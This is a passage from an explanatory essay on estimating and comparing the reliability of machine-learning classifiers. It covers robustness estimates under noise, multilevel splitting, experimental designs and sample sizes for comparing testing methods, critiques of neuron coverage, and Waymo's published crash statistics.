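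The independence assumption can also make the upper limit too low. With 62,500 equally important cells, independent errors mostly cancel, so the error in the sum is 250 times smaller than if they all went in the same direction. But wrong votes make all the affected estimates too low, so these errors don't cancel. Zhao and colleagues admit that independence is hard to justify.

*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a more cautious method for classifiers in self-driving cars. An assessor starts with a set of possible beliefs about the failure rate and reports the result for the belief that least supports the reliability claim. The assessor doesn't have to choose a single distribution, but the method still assumes independent inputs and a stable profile.

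On the image datasets, the estimate is higher than the test error because it includes the effect of added random noise. The CIFAR-10 network gets 8.5% of the unaltered test pictures wrong and fails much more often once noise is added. Either figure could be closer to the error rate users experience, depending on their cameras. The test photos already contain camera noise, so adding more makes the estimate too high if users' photos are similar. If users have much worse cameras, the test error is too low.

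The estimate also depends on the type of noise. In the model, all versions of a picture within a cell are equally likely, as if each pixel varied separately. But dimmer light, for example, changes all the pixels together, and a network may be much more or much less reliable under that change than under separate ones.

### Too many cells to test

A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values, and dividing the range of each into just ten parts would give $10^{3072}$ cells. For pictures, Zhao and colleagues therefore divided the compressed space of an autoencoder, which has eight values per picture for MNIST and 16 for CIFAR-10. They tested only the most probable cells, 170,000 for MNIST and 23,000 for CIFAR-10, by adding noise to many pictures from each cell. Testing took 0.43 seconds per cell for MNIST and 6.74 for CIFAR-10, or about 20 and 43 hours of computing respectively.

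They suggest testing enough cells to cover, say, 99% of use and assuming that the classifier always fails in the rest. This is safe, but the estimate can never be lower than 0.01. To show that θ is below $10^{-4}$, testers would have to cover more than 99.99% of use. Testers could instead give the untested cells the average failure rate of the tested ones, but this assumes that rare inputs are no harder to classify than common ones.

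In the extended version of the model, Dong and colleagues pick $k$ pictures at random from a dataset, measure the failure rate $\lambda_i$ among noisy versions of each, and estimate θ by

$$\hat\theta=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k}w_i\lambda_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{k}w_i},$$

where $w_i$ is the estimated density around picture $i$. This appears to count how common a picture is twice. If the dataset represents use, common kinds of picture already appear more often in the sample, so every picture should have the same weight.

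The effect can be large. In the earlier example, 10% of photos are dim, and the model fails on 5% of the dim photos and 0.1% of the bright ones, so θ is 0.0059. If the density around bright photos is nine times as high as around dim ones, the formula gives 0.0016. The formula's weights would be right if the pictures were spread evenly over the input space, regardless of how often they occur in use. For pictures sampled from use, testers can take a plain average of the failure rates, much like the measure of risk in *Statistically robust neural network classification* (Wang, Webb and Rainforth, 2021).

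Dong and colleagues used their formula to compare ordinary and adversarially trained networks.

| Network | Test error | Estimated θ |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary training | 0.0235 | 0.00047 |
| MNIST, adversarial training | 0.0212 | 0.00018 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 0.0854 | 0.315 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 0.1628 | 0.097 |

The estimate for the ordinary MNIST network is about a fiftieth of its test error and less than a seventieth of the estimate from the first version of the model. Double counting may explain part of the difference. Another likely reason is that the sample seems to include the 60,000 pictures used for training, since its size of 70,000 matches that of the whole MNIST dataset.

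On CIFAR-10, adversarial training nearly doubled the test error but cut the estimated θ by more than two-thirds. The estimate of 0.097 is hard to believe for new pictures, because the network misclassifies 16% of them even without added noise. It misclassifies only 0.13% of its training pictures, so including them in the sample would make it look much more reliable than it is.

The ranking of the two CIFAR-10 networks may still be right for users whose pictures all carry noise of up to 0.1, the amount tested, but not for users whose pictures resemble the unaltered test set. This fits the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, in which adversarial training improved robustness to random noise but lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures.

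Dong and colleagues also applied the method to robots that detect objects with a camera. In a simulated underwater vehicle, adversarial training lowered the average precision, a measure of detection accuracy, from 0.92 to 0.85 but improved the estimated θ. In a ground vehicle that reads traffic signs, the score fell from 0.99 to 0.80, and to 0.52 for one-way signs. Dong and colleagues warn that such a large loss of accuracy can make the system less reliable overall.

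### Measuring very rare failures

For many images, random noise causes failures so rarely that ordinary sampling is unlikely to find one. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) estimates the probability of these failures with adaptive multilevel splitting, which expresses one very small probability as a product of larger ones.

Let $s(x)$ be the network's highest score for a wrong label minus its score for the right one, so that the network fails when $s(x)\ge0$. The method works as follows:

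1. Draw 10,000 random versions of the picture and find the level $L_1$ that the top tenth of their scores reach.
2. Discard the other nine-tenths and copy the remaining versions at random until there are 10,000 again.
3. Change each copy in many small random steps, rejecting any step that would take its score below $L_1$ or the picture outside the allowed noise.
4. Find the level $L_2$ that the top tenth now reach, and continue in the same way until the level reaches zero.

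With $L_0=-\infty$ and a final level $L_K=0$, the failure probability is

$$P(s\ge0)=\prod_{k=1}^{K}P(s\ge L_k\mid s\ge L_{k-1}).$$

If eight stages each keep a tenth of the versions, and 30% of the versions in the ninth stage fail, the estimate is $0.1^8\times0.3$, or three in a billion. Ordinary sampling would need about 33 billion versions to produce 100 failures at this rate.

Webb and colleagues tested the method on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. The network came with 500 safety properties, and formal verification had shown that it could violate 172 of them. Multilevel splitting found violations of all 172 and typically took about three seconds per property. Ordinary sampling took about three minutes per property, with ten billion samples, and missed eight of the rarest. Neither method reported a violation of the other 328 properties.

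Multilevel splitting would run forever on a network that never fails, so testers treat any probability below a chosen threshold as zero. A result of zero therefore doesn't prove that the network is safe. The method depends on scores rising gradually towards a failure, so it could miss a small failure region surrounded by inputs with low scores. The copies also start out identical, so taking too few random steps to separate them can bias the estimate, and larger pictures need more steps.

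In another experiment, Webb and colleagues tracked a digit classifier as they trained it to resist changes of up to 0.1 per pixel. It also became more robust to random changes of up to 0.2. But its robustness to changes of up to 0.3 began to fall after about 20 rounds, which a developer who measured only the smaller changes would have missed.

Failure probabilities can distinguish networks that a yes-or-no test cannot. Dong and colleagues measured them around one CIFAR-10 picture. The ordinary network failed on 42% of the noisy versions, and the adversarially trained one on about two in $10^{22}$. A formal verification tool could not prove either network robust. For estimating θ, however, the difference between a cell failure rate of $10^{-22}$ and one of $10^{-10}$ hardly matters. Even if every cell had the higher rate, θ would be only $10^{-10}$, and one wrongly labelled cell could easily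 add more than that.

Zhao lists 15 papers on estimating probabilistic robustness and related measures, almost all about image classifiers. Some methods use the network's gradients to find failures with less computation. Others cover rotated and shifted images, or use Hoeffding's inequality to give a guaranteed limit on the failure rate instead of an estimate. After testing $n$ random versions of an input, the probability that the true failure rate exceeds the observed one by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most $e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. For 95% confidence, the guarantee requires about 15,000 versions with $\varepsilon=0.01$ and 150 million with $\varepsilon=10^{-4}$, so it needs far more testing when failures are rare and $\varepsilon$ must be small.

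### Unknown noise and unknown use

All these methods need a noise distribution, and testers mostly choose uniform or Gaussian noise for convenience. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, look for the most harmful distribution in a set $\mathcal P$ of possible ones:

$$NPPR(x)=\inf_{\omega\in\mathcal P}\;\mathbb E_{\delta\sim\omega(\cdot\mid x)}\big[I\{f(x+\delta)=y\}\big]$$

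For example, if a network is right on 99% of versions with uniform noise and 90% with blotchy noise, and $\mathcal P$ contains only those two distributions, the score is 90%. The score can't be higher than the network's accuracy under any distribution in the set, or lower than its adversarial robustness.

A mixture of several bell curves describes the noise. The program draws a coarse pattern from this mixture, enlarges it to the size of the picture, and scales it to stay within the limit. Training adjusts the mixture to lower the network's score for the right label towards its highest score for a wrong one. Adding random noise from the trained mixture to test pictures then gives the robustness score.

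The table shows results for a ResNet-18 network on CIFAR-10. Each figure is the percentage of correctly classified pictures that stay correct. The limits are on the usual pixel scale of 0 to 255.

| Change | Up to 4 | Up to 8 | Up to 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform noise | 99.7% | 99.3% | 97.3% |
| Most harmful noise found | 95.6% | 86.5% | 64.9% |
| 10-step PGD | 34.9% | 6.3% | 0.05% |

With changes of up to 16, a tester who assumed uniform noise could underestimate the failure rate by a factor of 13. This rate excludes the 12% of pictures that the network gets wrong without noise. With those included, the network gets up to 15% of all pictures wrong under uniform noise and up to 43% under the most harmful noise found.

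The 64.9% isn't a guaranteed minimum. In that experiment, the noise could depend on a picture's label but not on the picture itself. When it could depend on both, the score was 76.3%, although the worst noise of that kind should be at least as harmful. The search evidently missed the worst distribution in that case, and it may have missed it in the others too.

The result also depends on which distributions are in $\mathcal P$. If $\mathcal P$ includes every possible distribution, one of them always produces the worst change, and the score is the same as adversarial robustness. Wang and colleagues fit the noise to training pictures and the network's answers, not to recordings from cameras, so it may be much more harmful than the noise in users' photos. If the network still does well, a company has some reassurance without measuring the real noise, but if it does badly, the company needs to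 measure the noise from its cameras.

Uncertainty about what kinds of input users send can matter just as much. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) gives the example of GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model that scored 90.9% on one reading test and 55.2% on another. It would answer 87% of questions correctly for a user whose questions were 90% like those in the first test and 10% like those in the second, but only 59% for a user with the opposite mix.

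*More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) applies the idea of cells to groups of language models that work together, with types of task in place of small regions of pixels. It estimates each type's share of use with the imprecise Dirichlet model, which gives a range instead of a single number. If $m$ of $M$ logged tasks are of one type, the range is

$$\frac{m}{M+s}\;\text{ to }\;\frac{m+s}{M+s},$$

where $s$ expresses how cautious the assessor wants to be. With $s=2$, three hard tasks in a log of 50 give a range of 5.8% to 9.6%. If the model fails on half the hard tasks and no others, θ is between 0.029 and 0.048. The range allows for a small log, but not for one from the wrong users.

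### From a classifier to a whole system

Other parts of a system may catch a misclassification before it causes an accident. Dong and colleagues start with the accidents the whole system must avoid and work back to the highest failure rate the classifier can be allowed. They demonstrate this on the underwater vehicle, which inspects pipelines and other equipment.

The first step is a hazard and operability study, in which experts consider what would happen if each flow of data in the vehicle were late, missing or wrong. For example, a misclassified object could send the vehicle off course and too close to a pipeline. A fault tree then combines the causes of each accident. The probabilities of rare failures roughly add up when any one of them is enough to cause the accident, and the probabilities of two independent failures multiply when both must happen together.

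Suppose the vehicle gets too close only if the classifier mislabels a pipeline and a backup detector also fails. If the limit is one such event in 10,000 encounters and the backup fails 1% of the time, the classifier can be wrong up to 1% of the time. These figures are invented, and the calculation assumes that the two fail independently. If both use the same camera, murky water could make them fail together.

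The same problem arises when language models check each other's work, which is why *More Agents, More Reliable?* estimates failure rates separately for each type of task. Suppose two models read every document, and the system fails only if both are wrong. Each fails on 1% of easy documents, which make up 90% of the total, and on 50% of hard ones, so each has a θ of 0.059. Multiplying the two gives 0.0035. But even if the models fail independently within each type, the system's failure rate is

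$$0.9\times0.01^2+0.1\times0.5^2\approx0.025,$$

about seven times as high.

Dong and colleagues then compare the upper limit for the classifier's failure rate with the rate that the fault tree allows. If the limit is too high, developers retrain the classifier or change another part of the vehicle and repeat the assessment. The method counts only misclassifications that affect safety. Because successive video frames are nearly identical, it counts only the first frame in which an object appears.

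Their safety argument covers whether the vehicle labels an object correctly, but not whether it locates the object accurately, detects it in time or keeps track of it. They suggest that the vehicle should be at least as safe as human divers or operators of remotely controlled vehicles, but there may be too few records of human performance to set a target. Zhao's 2025 list of the field's open problems still included a complete case study that goes from robustness measurements to a safety claim for a whole system.

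## Comparing testing methods by the reliability they deliver

Suppose the developers of the animal app have a fixed sum to spend on making it more reliable. They could pay people to label users' photos, search for adversarial examples with PGD, or focus that search on the kinds of photo users often send. To find out which works best, they could take identical copies of the model, spend the same sum on each in a different way, and compare the failure rates θ that remain. Frankl and colleagues compared testing methods by the remaining failure rate in their calculations, but they considered the evidence from real software projects inconclusive.

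### Five ways to spend the same budget

Frankl and colleagues divide the cost of testing into producing the test cases, running the program and checking the results. With a neural network, developers also pay for retraining. In the following example, with invented prices, each copy of the model has a testing and retraining budget of $6,000, of which retraining takes $1,000. Each row is one arm of the experiment, as in a medical trial.

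| Arm | What the other 5,000 dollars buys |
|---|---|
| No further testing | Nothing (the model trains again on its old data) |
| Random operational inputs | 10,000 users' photos, labelled at 50 cents each |
| Adversarial testing | 500,000 PGD searches at 1 cent each |
| Distribution-aware testing | An estimated operational profile for 1,000 dollars and 8,000 searches at 50 cents each |
| Mixture | 5,000 labelled photos and 250,000 PGD searches |

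Every arm gets the same number of training steps, so none gains just by training for longer. The arms should also use the same amount of resources, even if they then produce very different numbers of test cases. On CIFAR-10, for example, the genetic algorithm of Huang and colleagues took about 70 times as long as PGD, so running the same number of searches with each would give the genetic algorithm far more time. If people have to check that adversarial examples still match their labels, their time should be counted too.

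The random-input arm is essential. Suppose adversarial testing lowers θ from 2.0% to 1.5%, but spending the same money on random photos would have lowered it to 1.4%. Without the random-input arm, the developers would credit the adversarial search with an improvement that random photos could have delivered for less money. Huang and colleagues' comparison of five sources of test cases had no such arm.

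Randomly chosen inputs also include adversarial examples if users send them. In *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a digit classifier on a collection in which attacks had altered half the pictures, and it classified only 50% correctly. Adding 50 to 200 randomly chosen pictures from the collection to its training data raised its accuracy by an average of 38 percentage points.

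The Mars experiment by Attaoui and Pastore comes close to this design. They retrained the terrain network on its old photos alone, on those photos plus random simulator images, and on those photos plus images found by one of five searches. They then scored every version on the same separate set of Mars photos, with 1 meaning a perfect terrain map.

| Training data added | 5th percentile | Median | 75th percentile | Average |
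|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 0.01 | 0.44 | 0.77 | 0.49 |
| None, old photos only | 0.17 | 0.47 | 0.63 | 0.49 |
| Random simulator images | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.51 |
| Images found by search | 0.19–0.21 | 0.49–0.53 | 0.66–0.69 | 0.51–0.53 |

The best search raised the median by 0.09 compared with the original network. Training for longer on the old photos accounts for 0.03 of that gain and adding random images for another 0.02, which leaves 0.04 for the search itself. Training for longer also improved the worst results and lowered the best ones, so the average stayed the same.

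Attaoui and Pastore stress that the searches helped most with the worst images, since the 5th percentile was about 0.20 with the searches and only 0.11 with random images. But the gain over training on the old photos alone was just 0.02 to 0.04. The random images also came from the simulator, so the experiment can't show whether more real photos from Mars, if available, would have helped more.

### Scoring every arm on the same inputs

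The models from every arm of the comparison need to be tested on the same random sample of operational inputs, which must not have been used for searching for failures, training or choosing between models. Photos from a later month and from different users are safest, because otherwise two nearly identical photos of the same dog could end up in the training data and the test.

When Zhang and colleagues compared 15 ways of choosing inputs to label, they instead scored each method on the inputs it had not chosen. One method, DSA, chooses inputs that produce unusual activity in the network, especially activity like that produced by inputs from another class. The next table compares DSA with random selection for a network that misread 132 of 10,000 handwritten digits. The second and fourth rows are calculated from the published averages.

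| | Random selection | DSA |
|---|---|---|
| Failures among the 125 digits selected, on average | 1 | 60 |
| Failure rate on the other digits before retraining | 1.33% | 0.73% |
| Gain in accuracy on them | 0.96 points | 0.42 points |
| Failure rate on them after retraining | 0.37% | 0.31% |

Random selection seems better by gain, and DSA by final failure rate. Neither comparison is fair, because DSA had removed almost half the failures from its own test data, so even a perfect network could have gained only 0.73 points. Testing both methods on the same sample would have avoided this problem.

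The experiment also needs several budgets, because a method that is best with a small budget may not be best with a larger one, as the formulas for debug and operational testing showed. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, a method that chooses a varied set of inputs gave the smallest average gain of all the methods with 50 inputs (0.89 points) and the largest with 200 (4.76 points). Methods that choose the inputs a network is least sure about fell in the ranking as the budget grew.

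For each arm, the developers should separately count the inputs that retraining repaired and those it broke. θ could fall by half a percentage point because retraining repaired 0.5% of inputs and broke none, or because it repaired 3% and broke 2.5%. In the second case, many users would find that the app no longer recognises photos it used to recognise.

The developers also need a separate θ for severe failures. They have to define the severity classes before they see the results, since they might otherwise draw the line wherever their preferred method looks best. The same is true of the operational profiles they consider plausible for the future. If they record the failure rate for each kind of photo, they can recalculate θ for any mix. In this invented example, the better arm depends on how many photos are dim:

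| | Random-input arm | Adversarial arm |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate on bright photos | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Failure rate on dim photos | 7.0% | 5.0% |
| θ with 10% dim photos | 1.51% | 1.67% |
| θ with 30% dim photos | 2.73% | 2.41% |

The adversarial arm is better if more than about 17% of photos are dim. A company that expects many new users in northern countries might choose it even though it is worse today. Stratified sampling would let the company measure the failure rate on dim photos more precisely.

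### How many inputs the comparison needs

Suppose the model has a θ of 2.0%, and retraining lowers it to 1.5%. The developers want an 80% chance of detecting a fall of this size, which statisticians call 80% power. They also want no more than a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none. If they test the old and new models on two separate random samples, each sample needs

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[\theta_1(1-\theta_1)+\theta_2(1-\theta_2)\big]}{(\theta_1-\theta_2)^2}\approx 10{,}800$$

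photos. The constants 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the 5% level and the 80% power.

The samples have to be this large partly because one of them may happen to contain harder photos. Testing both models on the same photos removes that source of error. McNemar's test, a standard method for paired yes-or-no results, then looks only at the photos that exactly one of the models gets right. Let $b$ be the number that retraining repaired and $c$ the number it broke. The estimated fall in θ is $(b-c)/n$. If the true θ has not changed, each of these photos is as likely to be a repair as a breakage, like heads or tails in a coin toss. The difference is significant at the 5% level if

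$$\frac{|b-c|}{\sqrt{b+c}}>1.96.$$

To plan the test, the developers have to guess the share of inputs that retraining repairs, $r$, and the share that it breaks, $s$. The number of photos they need is approximately

$$n=\frac{\Big(1.96\sqrt{r+s}+0.84\sqrt{r+s-(r-s)^2}\Big)^2}{(r-s)^2}.$$

With $r=0.7\%$ and $s=0.2\%$, this gives about 2,800 photos, roughly a quarter of the size of each separate sample. A typical sample of 2,800 would contain about 20 repairs and six breakages. Their difference divided by the square root of their sum is $14/\sqrt{26}$, or about 2.7, which is well above 1.96.

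The paired test saves fewer photos when retraining changes more of the model's answers. If retraining repairs 1.5% of inputs and breaks 1.0%, θ still falls by half a percentage point, but the test needs about 7,800 photos. If one failure in 20 is severe, and retraining repairs and introduces severe failures in the same proportions as in the first example, detecting the fall in severe failures takes 20 times as many photos as in that example, or about 56,000.

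Comparing two arms with each other is harder than comparing either with the original model, because both have probably improved. Suppose testing with random photos lowers θ to 1.6% and adversarial testing lowers it to 1.5%. If the adversarial arm's model is right on 0.5% of inputs that the random arm's model gets wrong, and the reverse is true for 0.4%, a paired test needs about 70,600 photos to detect the difference.

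The developers don't need labels for all 70,600 photos. If two classifiers give a photo the same label, they are either both right or both wrong, so the photo can't affect $b-c$. The developers can therefore run both models on the unlabelled photos and pay for labels only where the answers differ. In this example, the answers differ on 0.9% of the photos, plus any that both models get wrong in different ways, so between about 640 and 1,400 photos need labels. This method measures the difference between the arms but not θ, which still requires a random sample of labelled photos. It also doesn't work for chatbots, since two chatbots rarely give exactly the same answer.

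Five arms make ten pairs, and if each comparison has a 5% chance of a false alarm, at least one false alarm is fairly likely. Testing each pair at the 0.5% level corrects for this, but raises the number of photos in the first paired example from 2,800 to about 4,800. The developers could instead choose in advance the comparison they care about most, such as adversarial testing versus testing with random inputs.

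McNemar's test compares two particular models, not the methods that produced them. Chance affects both the choice of test cases and the retraining, for example through the order of the training pictures. Developers therefore need to repeat each arm several times, including the search or sampling as well as the retraining, with different random seeds (the numbers that determine a program's random choices).

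Suppose θ varies between repetitions with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. Two equally good methods, each tried once, would then typically differ by about 0.14 points. Detecting a true difference of 0.1 points would take about 16 repetitions of each method even if the developers knew every model's θ exactly, so more test photos can't make up for too few repetitions.

Attaoui and Pastore retrained ten networks for each way of choosing images, each on the results of a separate search. With ten pairs of networks, their statistical test can't give a p-value below about 0.002. They report p-values as low as $10^{-99}$, so they must have run the test on individual images instead. These values are strong evidence that the networks they trained differ, but much weaker evidence that another ten searches would give the same ranking.

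### Failures found

An experiment like this takes a lot of resources, so researchers usually compare testing methods by something easier to measure, most often the number of failures found. Results from Zhang and colleagues show that this measure can be badly misleading. In one of their settings, a network had to detect malware in a mixture of Android apps from its original period and from 2019. DSA selected 125 apps on average, and the network misclassified all of them, while random selection found only five failures. Retraining on the apps selected by DSA lowered the network's accuracy on the remaining apps by 27.9 points, while retraining on the randomly selected apps raised it by 0.8.

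Scoring each method on the apps it didn't select can't explain a gap this large, because removing 125 failures from 16,000 apps changes the starting accuracy by less than one point. The gap more likely arose because the networks in this setting were retrained only on the selected apps, and DSA's selection included no app that the network had classified correctly. Kaushik and colleagues' question-answering models also did worse on ordinary text after training only on successful attacks. Mixing in old data would probably have prevented most of this damage, which can't be predicted from a count of failures.

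DSA found the most misclassified inputs on average, but it gave a smaller reliability gain than random selection in at least 20 of the 22 classification settings. Zhang and colleagues still recommend DSA to testers who want to find faults.

Many of the failures may also have the same cause. On film reviews, DSA found 123 failures that fell into two groups of similar inputs, while random selection found 21 that fell into four. To check whether the failures in a group share a cause, Zhang and colleagues retrained networks on most of the failures from one group. On average for each dataset, this repaired 67% to 87% of that group's remaining failures, but only 16% to 32% of the failures in other groups. The groups therefore behave somewhat like failure regions, though repairing one also fixes some failures in others. Counting groups is better than counting failures, but it still doesn't measure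 how often users encounter each group.

Frankl and colleagues point out that a method's ability to find failures may be the right measure for deciding when to stop testing. If a method that is very good at exposing failures finds none, testers have more reason for confidence than if a weak method finds none.

### Attack success and neuron coverage

The attack success rate is the share of starting pictures for which an attack finds a failure. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) say in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* that researchers judge attacks largely by this rate and by how much the attack has to change the picture. The rate does not measure what share of a picture's nearby versions fail, so it can stay the same while reliability improves a great deal. In the *PRBench* experiments, for example, attacks succeeded on every CIFAR-10 picture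 against both the ordinary network and the one trained on uniform noise, although the noise-trained network was much more accurate under strong random noise.

A lower attack success rate after retraining may also mean only that the model has learned to resist that particular attack. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) found that retraining on examples from gradient-based attacks such as PGD did not fix the failures found by another kind of search. Any method can look like the best if researchers score each one on the kind of failure it finds.

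Neuron coverage is an older measure of testing. Programmers often check how much of a program's code their tests have run, since a test can't reveal a mistake in a line that never runs. Neuron coverage applies this idea to neural networks by measuring the share of neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold for at least one test input. In a small example from Harel-Canada and colleagues, the same input to a six-neuron network gives 67% coverage with a threshold of 0 and 17% with a threshold of 0.75.

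The comparison with code is weak, because a neuron doesn't contain a separate piece of the program that is either right or wrong. A network may fail on an input even if earlier tests have activated all its neurons. Harel-Canada and colleagues modified two standard attacks to also increase coverage, and generated 2,095 sets of tests for eight networks. Only two of 64 results showed a strong positive link between coverage and the number of failures found, and 33 showed a negative one. Raising coverage also tended to make the test images less natural.

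*There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) found a weak negative correlation between neuron coverage and one robustness score, and no correlation with another. According to *Is Neuron Coverage Needed to Make Person Detection More Robust?* (2022), the 2019 study examined 100 networks and found that those whose coverage rose after retraining had not necessarily become more robust.

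Newer versions of the measure also have problems. One, NLC, avoids thresholds by measuring how widely the neurons' outputs vary and how they vary together. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) shows that NLC can fall when testers add tests. If two inputs give a neuron outputs of +10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two inputs with outputs of +5 and −5 reduces it to 62.5, although both original inputs are still in the set. The inventors of NLC proposed ignoring any test that lowers the score, but then the score depends on the order of the tests. In experiments by Kim and colleagues, changing the order lowered the score by up to 10.42%.

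Coverage may still help to choose training data. In the comparison by Zhang and colleagues, selecting inputs for high neuron coverage raised accuracy after retraining by an average of 4.39 points over 30 settings, compared with 4.04 for random selection. The difference is small, and a few settings with very large gains dominate both averages, but the comparison does measure accuracy, which a coverage score does not.

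### What recent comparisons measure

Few studies report how reliable a model is after testers have found failures and developers have retrained it. Asgari and colleagues, and Guerriero and colleagues in *DeepSample*, compared testing methods without retraining the models. *MetaSel* (2025), which presents a method for choosing tests for fine-tuned models, measures success as the number of failures found divided by the most that any method could have found with the same budget.

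| Study | Main score | Random arm | Test data after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asgari and colleagues | Accuracy estimates and failures found | Yes | No retraining |
| Guerriero and colleagues, *DeepSample* | Accuracy estimates and failures found | Yes | No retraining |
| Guerriero and colleagues, retraining loop | Accuracy on new inputs in each cycle | No | New digits, some with swapped labels |
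| Zhang and colleagues | Failures found, accuracy estimates and accuracy after retraining | Yes | Inputs that each method left unselected |
| Attaoui and Pastore | Failures found and accuracy after retraining | Yes, from a simulator | One separate set of Mars photos |

Only Attaoui and Pastore compared methods on the same independent data after retraining, and they did so for one network. Their test set contains real photos but isn't a random sample of what a particular rover would see.

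Zhang and colleagues make a much broader comparison, with 13 networks and collections of digits, road images, film reviews and Android apps. Nine methods other than random selection work in all 30 settings. Five of them gave a larger average gain than random selection, by at most 0.42 points, and four gave a smaller one. The methods are compared at equal numbers of labels, which is close to equal cost if labelling is the main expense. The slowest method took about eight minutes of computing on average to choose 200 inputs, while labelling them at one minute each would take over three hours.

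However, all 15 methods choose from existing inputs. Some of the collections contained adversarial examples, but the study did not test searching for new ones. It therefore gives some evidence on which existing inputs to label, but little on whether the money would be better spent on such a search.

### What Waymo's crash figures can show

Companies can also measure reliability after release. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has published crash figures for 271.3 million driverless miles up to the end of June 2026. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* reports that Waymo's cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been over the same distance. The difference is 841 crashes, which implies about 185 for Waymo and 1,026 for human drivers.

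With this many crashes, chance has little effect on the result. The comparison with human drivers is less certain because they don't report every injury crash to the police, so Waymo adjusts the human figures. Clubic puts this correction at 32%. Without it, the reduction would be about three-quarters instead of 82%. The figures also apply only to a particular operational profile. Auto.cz's *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním* notes that they exclude motorways, that it rarely snows where the cars operate, and that the comparison can't allow for differences such as the time of day.

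An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by US insurers, supports the overall result. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports the study's figures as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, based on about 50 million driverless miles. But Clubic reports that Waymo's crash rate in Austin was 4% higher than human drivers'.

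These figures are much closer to delivered reliability than an attack success rate or a coverage score, but they can't show which testing method made the cars safer. Waymo's cars differ from ordinary ones in their sensors, maps, software and routes as well as in how engineers tested them. Critics cited in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) argue that comparing cars full of expensive sensors with the average human-driven car mainly shows how well automatic emergency braking works. No part of the fleet is known to have gone without adversarial testing, so there is no control group for measuring its effect.

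Waymo could in principle compare two testing methods by running two software versions side by side, each developed using a different method. At its current rate of about 0.68 injury crashes per million miles, each version would have to drive about 520 million miles to show that one has 20% fewer injury crashes than the other. The fleet added 50 million miles between the end of March and the end of June 2026, so the experiment would take about five years at that pace. If one version halved the crash rate, each would need to drive about 70 million miles.

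Counting every crash would give an answer sooner but would mostly measure minor crashes. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* reports that only 10.7% of Waymo's crashes between June 2025 and May 2026 caused any injury. Crash counts can also miss failures. The same article reports that Waymo paused its freeway service in May to improve how its cars handle construction sites, although federal records showed no construction-site crashes in Phoenix.

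The developers of the animal app could run the experiment much more easily. They could show users the current model's answers and, for a random sample of photos, have the models from the other arms label them too in the background. Each sampled photo would give a paired result under real conditions, and users would never see an untried model's answers. Anthropic did something similar when it ran its final classifier system on a month of real traffic without blocking anything. Replaying recorded drives works less well for cars, because the recording can't show how other drivers would have reacted if the car had braked sooner or taken a different lane.
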